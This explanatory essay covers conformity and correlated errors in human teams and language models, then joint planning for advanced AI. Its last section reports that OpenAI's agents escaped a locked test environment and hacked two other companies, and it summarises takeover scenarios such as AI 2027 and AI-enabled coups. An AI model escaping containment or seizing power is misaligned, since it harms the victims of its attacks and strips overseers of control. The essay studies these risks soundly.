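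Conformity rates vary so much between set-ups that no single figure describes all AI models. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time to a majority of six and 32.6% to a majority of three. The plausibility of the majority's answer also matters. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models to choose a missing word in ten sentences, then told them that other participants had all chosen a different one. Being told that ten others had chosen a word made the models choose it 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes suggested it themselves, but no more often if its meaning was far from that of their own favourite.

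This pattern would matter in a crisis because the wrong diagnosis that misleads a group is usually plausible. But several words can fit a blank equally well, so a model that switches between them hasn't made a mistake. The result shows that a majority can settle a close choice, but it doesn't show that one can override strong evidence.

Debate between agents can remove disagreement without removing mistakes. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate eliminated almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A vote to verify the answers could correct some errors before the debate but none afterwards. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), small models adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time and were less accurate than without debate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that groups seldom overturned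 a wrong consensus, but that these reversals improved accuracy the most. Someone who sees only the agents' final vote can't tell how many of them started with a different answer.

### How alike different models are

An organisation could try to avoid copying by asking several models separately. That helps only if the models would make different mistakes.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and had a program score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look alike when compared with answers about something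 else. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some convergence remained. But nobody can say whether the models are unusually alike without comparable answers from people, who have also likened time to a river since antiquity.

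Shared errors matter more for a diagnosis than shared metaphors do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline is low, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone, including people. But for someone relying on a vote among models, shared errors are equally harmful whether they come from tempting options or from similar training.

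In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

Mixing models from different developers makes their errors somewhat more independent, but how much depends on the models and the task. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors correlated at 0.68 when researchers asked one model repeatedly and at 0.47 across model families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had models judge other models' answers, found that errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and one with publicly available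 weights was only 0.07. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the best combined forecasts came from accurate but dissimilar models. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion may have to choose a somewhat weaker model because it makes different errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the models' correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had no information in common. The three models are also old and much less accurate than the human forecasters in the study.

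### What the advice does to people

Similar advice creates false agreement only if people follow it. Spiro looked for signs that people were following models' advice in 179 questions that were open on a forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning what was going to happen. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the people were experienced forecasters with little reason to defer to models that were weaker at forecasting.

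People seem to be swayed when AI advisers agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then see advice from one, three or five AI systems and decide again. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model, so people may treat a panel of modern chatbots differently.

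Experiments on creative work show the narrowing more directly. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments and found that people's ideas were about 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when they had AI help. This is a large effect, but it comes from few studies. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less varied when the AI led the work or made suggestions, but not in a question-based mode.

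A narrower range of ideas can help teams if AI advice steers them all away from poor explanations and towards the right one. But the advice could also lead them all to drop the right explanation. None of these experiments compared the diagnoses of several teams that used the same AI adviser in an emergency, so it is still an inference that the similarity seen in slogans and product ideas would extend to mistakes in a crisis.

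### When models bring out what a group has missed

AI can also help people with hidden-profile tasks, which groups of agents do badly. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hidden-profile task about hiring. In some groups, a language model followed the online discussion and stepped in when it seemed useful, by summarising, prompting quiet members or arguing for a neglected candidate. It was not told who the best candidate was. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without help.

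When the model addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7. But groups with a facilitator were much more likely to reach unanimity, and Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore come from winning over a last dissenter in groups that already favoured the best candidate. In a group that favoured a worse candidate, the same push towards agreement could do harm.

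Simple instructions can also make models' own output more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the measured variety of their metaphors rose sharply, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to reason step by step raised the number of distinct combinations among 830 ideas from 85 to 152.

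Instructions can improve agents' discussions too. Li and colleagues told agents to share one or two relevant facts each and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, then to weigh the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 groups went from 3.7% to 80% correct, and two Gemini models improved almost as much. Telling one agent in four to dissent had less consistent effects. On three of the tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The Gemini agents were already pooling their facts well, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted this.

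## Which methods help groups notice that they are wrong

People also appoint dissenters, as Li and colleagues did with one AI agent in four. Other methods are to imagine that the group's plan has failed, to compare several explanations in a table, or to bring in somebody new. Most of these methods make people think of more objections, but there is much less evidence that they make a group's conclusions more accurate.

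### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A group that uses a devil's advocate asks one member to argue against the favoured option before it decides. The role is meant to interrupt agreement that nobody has examined. It should also protect the objector, because everyone knows that objecting is her job. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 review found that individuals made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. This finding supports having some critic, but it doesn't show whether an appointed critic works as well as someone who really disagrees.

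In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissent with dissent requested by the experimenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a design in which each participant judged how much compensation to award and saw that two other people agreed with her on a low sum. In some conditions, a third person argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the person's true opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for it. The researchers wrote the arguments beforehand, so both kinds of dissenter made the same case.

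When participants listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered other views. In another experiment, people proposed more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one known to hold the opinion she had been asked to argue. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they can attribute it to the role the speaker was given.

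Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent leads people to the truth, because there is no correct amount of compensation. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions if their members disagreed before the discussion. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit when members disagreed about which of two inferior candidates was best, so the subject of the disagreement probably matters.

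A leader can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but she can ask all members to write down their diagnosis before they talk, then let anyone whose diagnosis differs speak first. If they all agree, an appointed critic is probably still worth having, though the group may answer the critic's objections, feel that it has been thorough, and become more confident in the same mistake.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

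In a premortem, group members assume that their plan has already failed and each writes down why. The group then collects the reasons and revises the plan. The exercise is meant to reduce overconfidence and the worry that criticising a plan looks disloyal.

*The premortem*, by Collins, summarises the main test of the premortem method, which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins published in 2010. Each of 178 university students used one of five procedures to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

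But a fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and nobody carried out the plan to see whether it worked. Collins also quotes a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiments behind that figure compared how people explained certain and uncertain events, and a longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

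Later studies are more relevant to crisis teams. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, had 52 army cadets work in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. The teams used a premortem in half of the exercises and the army's standard review in the other half. Unlike the students in 2010, the cadets had to carry out their own plans. Gandhi (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people in total and included a condition in which people imagined success, which is a useful comparison because any extra time spent thinking about a plan might help. But the participants were predicting basketball and fantasy football results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams, so the studies don't show whether a premortem helps a team in an emergency.

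A premortem also depends on what its participants can imagine. British officials who expected influenza could have held one in 2016 and listed many plausible reasons hospitals might run out of beds, without asking whether the government could stop the virus from spreading.

### Second looks during a medical emergency

A surgical team with a deteriorating patient has no time for a premortem, but a doctor can explain her reasoning aloud as she works so that colleagues can correct mistakes in it. In a study by Tschan and colleagues, groups that reasoned more explicitly tended to make better diagnoses, although speaking aloud can also spread an error.

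Checklists help with a different problem, forgetting steps under stress. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), 17 operating-theatre teams went through 106 simulated emergencies. They missed 6% of the essential steps with checklists and 23% when working from memory. The trial measured whether teams followed the right procedure, but a team that is sure of the wrong emergency may open the wrong checklist and follow it perfectly. A checklist can guard against this only if it includes steps for testing the diagnosis, such as passing a suction tube down the breathing tube before treating the patient for asthma.

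Another remedy is to ask for a fresh opinion from someone who hasn't already committed to the diagnosis. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut. A supervisor who had just arrived had them close a backup valve, which stopped the leak. This is a single case, famous partly because he was right, so it can't show how often newcomers help.

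Newcomers are also easy to mislead. If the team greets one with "she's having an asthma attack and isn't responding", he starts with the team's diagnosis and may fixate on it, as misled doctors did in one simulator trial. It is probably better to give him the readings and the treatments so far, and ask what he thinks before telling him what the team believes. This takes a minute or so of somebody's attention, which the team may not have.

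### Comparing explanations side by side

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help analysts choose between them. Slow machines in a data centre, for example, fit both a cyberattack and a cooling failure. Analysts then try to disprove each explanation and favour the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and list future events that would change it.

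Analysis of competing hypotheses aims to stop people from collecting support for a favourite hypothesis. Later trials don't bear out Heuer's claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the procedure is "proven". In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who hadn't. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

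The same experiment gives some idea of why. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written reasoning of the 50 randomly assigned analysts. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps and were less likely to use information about how common each possibility was to begin with. They note that the method can depart from correct probability reasoning when one explanation is much more likely than the others from the start.

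Suppose that 95% of slowdowns like this one come from cooling failures and 5% from attacks. An analyst finds three independent clues, each twice as likely in an attack as in a cooling failure. All three favour an attack, so a table of the clues would also point to an attack. But together the clues multiply the odds of an attack by 8, from 5:95 to 40:95, which is a probability of about 30%.

Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who used none. Arithmetic did help in the earlier experiment, where the average error fell by 61% after Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts. Averaging would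 have helped much less with the estimate of Iraq's weapons, because most of the analysts shared the same wrong assumption.

These trials are strong evidence against relying on the method to improve probability estimates, but weaker evidence against using it in a crisis, because the researchers supplied the explanations. A surgical team that has only thought of an airway spasm might benefit just from having to write down a second explanation.

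### Planning with several scenarios

Planners can protect themselves against a single mistaken expectation by testing the plan against several scenarios that call for different responses. Three scenarios of influenza pandemics of increasing severity would all have rested on the assumption that nobody could contain the virus, so none would have tested the plan against a virus that could be contained.

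*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a scenario technique called "What If?". Analysts suppose that an unexpected event has happened, work out how it could have come about, and list the signs that would have appeared along the way. The paper cites RAND Corporation research which found that American intelligence reports using structured techniques like this covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports. However, covering more outcomes does not necessarily help analysts judge which of them will happen. People may also prepare properly only for the scenario they already believed in and treat the others as a formality.

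### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence had a permanent unit for challenging assessments. The unit issued warnings, but the country was still taken by surprise in 2023.

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that the country's neighbours would not start a war they couldn't expect to win. Israelis call a fixed assumption of this kind a *conceptzia*. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit to question such assumptions, and Israel set one up. It became known as Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite view". *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how American agencies also tried to make devil's advocacy a regular part of their work in the mid-1970s.

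By 2023, the *conceptzia* was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet and could not carry out a large attack. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the unit disputed this four times. He sent notes to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September, and spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

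On 7 October, Hamas and its allies broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The officer described his warnings in a letter that December, when he had good reason to emphasise them. But other people could confirm or deny his claim that the two notes had circulated widely.

A general could plausibly have read the notes and done nothing, because the officer's argument, as The Times of Israel quotes it, was about Hamas's motives and gave no date, place or size for an attack. Others had more concrete evidence. The army had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". A sergeant in the electronic intelligence unit warned several senior intelligence officers that Hamas had been practising it, and Hanauer and Connell report that a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border saw people with maps examining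 the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. One commander threatened a soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about this "nonsense".

The sergeant and the border soldiers were sincere and had evidence, but the advantage that Nemeth and colleagues found for sincere dissent was not enough here. Rank seems to have mattered more. Hanauer and Connell also blame a dismissive attitude to women, who made up most of the border observers. The head of the unit could reach the most senior people and seems to have believed what he told them, but the problem in his case was that disagreeing was his job.

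A permanent critic's objections carry little information if she objects to nearly everything. Suppose one assessment in ten is wrong, and a critic objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. Her objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong only from 10% to 12%. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the unit, written partly by former insiders, which reports that constant challenge also wears down relations with the analysts. According to the history, the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it, and many assessments were too vague for anyone to challenge properly.

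By 2023 the unit also had only one civilian and a few reservists to question assessments of every threat Israel faced. But Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have convinced leaders who were unwilling to be persuaded. They are probably right that staffing wasn't decisive, since no one had to answer the unit's notes or act on them.

In inquiries published in February 2025, the army blamed the *conceptzia*. It found that the military had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its strength, according to Euronews (2025). The Jerusalem Post reports that nobody at any level, military or political, had seriously considered a mass invasion. Michigan Public (2025) reports a similar finding by Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, which had known of a Hamas invasion plan since 2018 but thought it unrealistic. The army also found too little critical internal review, according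 to the Center for Israel Education (2025), and JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* reports its conclusion that nobody had made a systematic or significant effort to challenge the prevailing view. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with four warnings in a week, unless the investigators did not consider notes from such a small unit a systematic effort.

The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If so, Israel had built a remedy for a leader who won't listen and then faced a mistake that nearly everyone shared. He may be overstating the contrast, given what the sergeant and the border soldiers reported. In *בין שני כישלונות* (“Between Two Failures”), Bar-Joseph also stresses that Israel neglected important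 ways of gathering information before 2023, which internal debate would not have fixed.

The intelligence directorate's inquiry recommended more diversity of opinion and more criticism. In Ynetnews' opinion article *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7*, a veteran of the directorate objects that Israel drew much the same conclusions after 1973. The explanation could still change. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that a further army investigation, into the handling of the Jericho Wall plan, was still under way in July 2026. Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026) reports that in October critics were still waiting for the government to appoint a state commission of inquiry.

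Telling analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was carrying out its invasion plan would have been easy, but nobody did so because officers considered the plan merely aspirational. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this by telephone, but Hamas had done the same thing in earlier exercises, and the officers had no agreed threshold for treating it as an alarm. At about 3:30 a.m., the chief of staff asked for a review that would challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader. The attack began about three hours later.

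### What more disagreement costs

Considering more explanations does not always help a group, because each one takes time to test. If doctors have twelve minutes to diagnose a patient and a proper test takes four, they can test three explanations, and a fourth is useful only if it replaces a weaker one. Doctors who keep adding possibilities can end up "vagabonding", or moving between explanations without testing any of them properly, as many did in Rudolph's simulation.

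Disagreement can also make it harder to act together. In Lim and Klein's study of army teams, those whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better, even when the models were less accurate than average. Teams with more conflict about their task tended to perform worse in De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, contrary to the common advice that such conflict is healthy. Some of those teams may have argued because they were already doing badly, but the finding is still a reason for caution about encouraging argument for its own sake.

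False alarms also do harm. An army that puts its border units on full alert after every ambiguous report will exhaust its soldiers and teach them to ignore later alerts. It is therefore reasonable for leaders to dismiss most warnings, and they would be right most of the time. The difficulty is deciding which warnings deserve a response, preferably before anyone has committed to a diagnosis.

### Agreeing on everything except the diagnosis

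As a compromise, a team could agree fully on how it works while keeping more than one explanation open. Members would agree on who does what, how to report a reading, and who can call a halt. They would act on the most likely diagnosis, but one person would keep track of the main alternative. This uses the distinction between teamwork and taskwork models. For example, a nurse and an anaesthetist can agree on who holds the airway while disagreeing about why it is blocked.

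The team also needs to agree beforehand on what would make it change course. Suppose the engineer and the operator in the data centre believe a cyberattack is slowing their machines. Before they cut the outside connections, they write down the following.

| Part of the signal | What they write |
|---|---|
| Working diagnosis | A cyberattack |
| Rival diagnosis | A cooling failure |
| Observation | How many machines return to normal speed after the operator cuts the connections |
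| First threshold | Fewer than half after 5 minutes |
| What changes | An engineer goes to inspect the cooling |
| Second threshold | Fewer than half after 10 minutes |
| What changes | The operator shuts down the hottest machines, and the team treats the cause as a cooling failure until the inspection shows otherwise |
| Who decides | The shift supervisor, who did not propose the diagnosis; if she can't be reached, the operator acts without her |

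The team can choose the thresholds by estimating how often each would give a false alarm. Suppose they are 80% sure of an attack. If they are right, they expect at least half of the machines to recover within 5 minutes in 60% of cases, and within 10 minutes in 90%. If the cooling has failed instead, something else might still relieve the machines, so they expect the same recovery within 5 minutes in 5% of cases, and within 10 minutes in 10%.

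If most of the machines are still slow after 5 minutes, the odds of an attack fall from 4 to 4 × 0.40/0.95, or about 1.7, a probability of 63%. An attack is still more likely than the rival diagnosis, so it would be too early to shut anything down, but an inspection has little downside. If most of the machines are still slow after 10 minutes, the odds are 4 × 0.10/0.90, or about 0.44, a probability of 31%. The rival diagnosis is now more likely, and waiting longer would let them overheat.

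The crew of the Deepwater Horizon explained away a pressure reading of 1,400 psi. A warning sign is harder to explain away if the team wrote it down beforehand. Naming the person who decides keeps everyone from noticing the sign and waiting for somebody else to act. The original plan should not continue by default, because a tired supervisor may do nothing.

Signals like this can still fail. The probabilities are guesses, and a team with a mistaken model may guess badly. A member who is sure of an attack can insist that the machines need a little longer. An opponent who learns the threshold can stay below it, or cross it repeatedly until the defenders stop responding. Frequent exercises can unintentionally have the same effect. A signal also covers only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. If the real cause is a faulty software update, the team in the data centre will correctly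 abandon its first diagnosis but then inspect a cooling system that works.

The evidence supports parts of this compromise more than it supports the combination. The 2005 laboratory study of teammates' mental models supports agreeing on how to work together, and Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with AI teams support making one member responsible for the whole. But neither study had teams keep rival diagnoses open, and the experiments by Nemeth, Veinott, Mandel and their colleagues did not combine shared roles with signals agreed in advance. A proper trial would give every team the same training in roles and have only some write signals in advance. It would also need emergencies in which the first diagnosis is right, because signals that help teams drop wrong diagnoses could also make them drop right ones.

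## Could joint planning for advanced AI fix one mistaken picture of the risk?

Companies, governments and researchers have begun to plan together for AI that could automate AI research and then most other intellectual work. They have no earlier transition of this kind to check their expectations against. British officials prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus, and AI planners could likewise agree on one danger and then face a different one.

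The worry is an argument with four premises:

1. People who plan together come to share one framing of the danger.
2. The framing is wrong in a way that changes what they should do.
3. Because they share it, they take longer to discover the mistake.
4. The delay does more harm than their coordination does good.

The conclusion depends on all four claims being true. Someone who thinks each has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones above it, should give the whole argument a chance of 0.7⁴, or 24%. That is low enough that joint planning should continue, but high enough to justify some effort to prevent the mistake.

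Direct evidence exists on whether AI planners share a framing, whether their assumptions contain mistakes, and whether they revise their forecasts. Nobody appears to have tested whether agreement slows their corrections, or whether that delay does more harm than coordination does good. Answers to those two questions are extrapolated from other teams.

### What the planners agree on

The best-known plan began as *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 about a fictional American company that automates its own research until its AI systems are far more capable than the people supervising them. In one ending, the systems kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the story.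 EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* describes tabletop exercises in which the group takes people from academia, technology and public policy through its scenarios. In July 2026, the group released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a month later it proposed rules for American companies.

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise in which players act as governments and companies competing to develop powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw that races were destabilising and that players often made international agreements that proved fragile. These lessons are plausible, but they depend partly on the game. Players cast as rivals in a race are likely to conclude that races are dangerous, and unlikely to discover a danger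 that the rules leave out.

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

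In November, both men made more specific proposals. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki suggested that companies each adopt "common limits" on their models and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

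Politicians have adopted much of this. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. California's November recommendations include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

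Most of these plans share a framing in which automated AI research is the event to prepare for and a slower pace at the leading companies is the main response. But signatures are a crude measure of what people believe. The Institute for Progress finds three separate claims in the July letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Someone could sign because she accepts the last two claims, even if she thinks the first is premature.

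People can also sign the same text while disagreeing about almost everything else. In November, Steven Pinker and Nate Soares both signed a statement attacking Anthropic, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Pinker, a psychologist, has long dismissed predictions of AI catastrophe, while Soares expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. A researcher could measure how similar planners' mental models are by having each planner rate pairs of concepts individually, as Lim and Klein did with soldiers.

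### Rival pictures of the danger

Other researchers reject this framing openly, and they disagree with one another too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them. They worry more about accidents, misuse and inequality than about AI escaping human control. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving cyberdefence, and they warn that restricting who may build AI would concentrate power. The pace of AI research in 2026 is hard to reconcile with gradual change inside the AI companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how quickly everyone else changes.

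*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI escapes or rebels, and each step could be legal, profitable and popular. Governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and people may lose the influence they would need to reverse the process.

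A third possibility is that the AI does exactly what its owners want. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a head of state or a company's leaders could seize power with AI systems loyal only to them. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. An obedient AI workforce would make their cooperation unnecessary.

The table shows what a slower pace at the leading companies would achieve if each picture were correct.

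| Picture of the danger | How the harm happens | Likely effect of slowing the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them | Gives people time to check |
| Normal technology | People misuse AI or adopt it carelessly | Small, and may take attention from resilience |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Postpones the harm, but no single model triggers an alarm |
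| Seizure of power | A few people control AI that obeys only them | Helps if outsiders can inspect the companies; could backfire if it leaves a few companies without rivals |

The field as a whole doesn't share one framing. The planners are also aware of alternatives, since one ending of *AI 2027* is partly about a small group with too much power. Some have also avoided a single storyline, such as the Centre for Future Generations, which began its scenarios by identifying 25 factors that could shape the course of AI.

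Still, disagreement among researchers doesn't guarantee that institutions will prepare for more than one danger, as Britain's influenza plan showed. A law on recursive self-improvement, with limits, inspectors and a budget, could entrench that view of the risk while academics still dispute it. Planners who draft and check their proposals with the same few AI models may also overlook the same objections.

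### Training compute as a measure of danger

Nobody can yet show which picture of the danger is correct, but there is already evidence against one assumption in current plans. Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which models are potentially dangerous.

For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers commonly estimate compute as

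compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 20 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would include this one. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this model would need about eight times as much training compute to qualify.

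On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports, though he may have been right about some other company's models.

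Whether a model falls below a legal threshold depends on what the law counts. The definition in SB 53, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) or other material changes. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from an Anthropic employee that the company's figure also includes these later stages. The two totals therefore seem comparable, and most of the year's Claude models probably fall outside California's definition.

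The European count of training compute is broader in one respect. The AI Act's preamble lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that one model produces to train another, while California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could use a large model to write high-quality training text for a small one, and the compute used to write it might count in Europe but not in California.

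The laws also use the threshold differently. In Europe, a model above it is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities, but a company can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. In California, a model below 10²⁶ isn't a frontier model. A company that has trained one larger model still counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well have duties under SB 53. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model wouldn't apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they are.

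A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one could take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In a little over two years, a model with the same ability would fall below even the European threshold.

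Some plans depend on compute more heavily than these laws do. According to backslashN, *Plan A* assumed that companies could safely publish improved methods because inspectors would monitor every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than planners thought, a group of computers too small to be inspected could become dangerous sooner. This is one reader's interpretation, which backslashN hoped was mistaken. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more compute. Training a model also takes less compute than discovering how to train it, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Monitoring large computing centres could therefore slow the discovery of new methods even if it couldn't stop people from using published ones.

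### Why lawmakers might keep a threshold

A compute threshold can be useful even if it misses some capable models. California's officials must review the definition every year and prefer one that is simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three. A test of a model's abilities may measure what matters more directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and the result depends on how the testers set it up.

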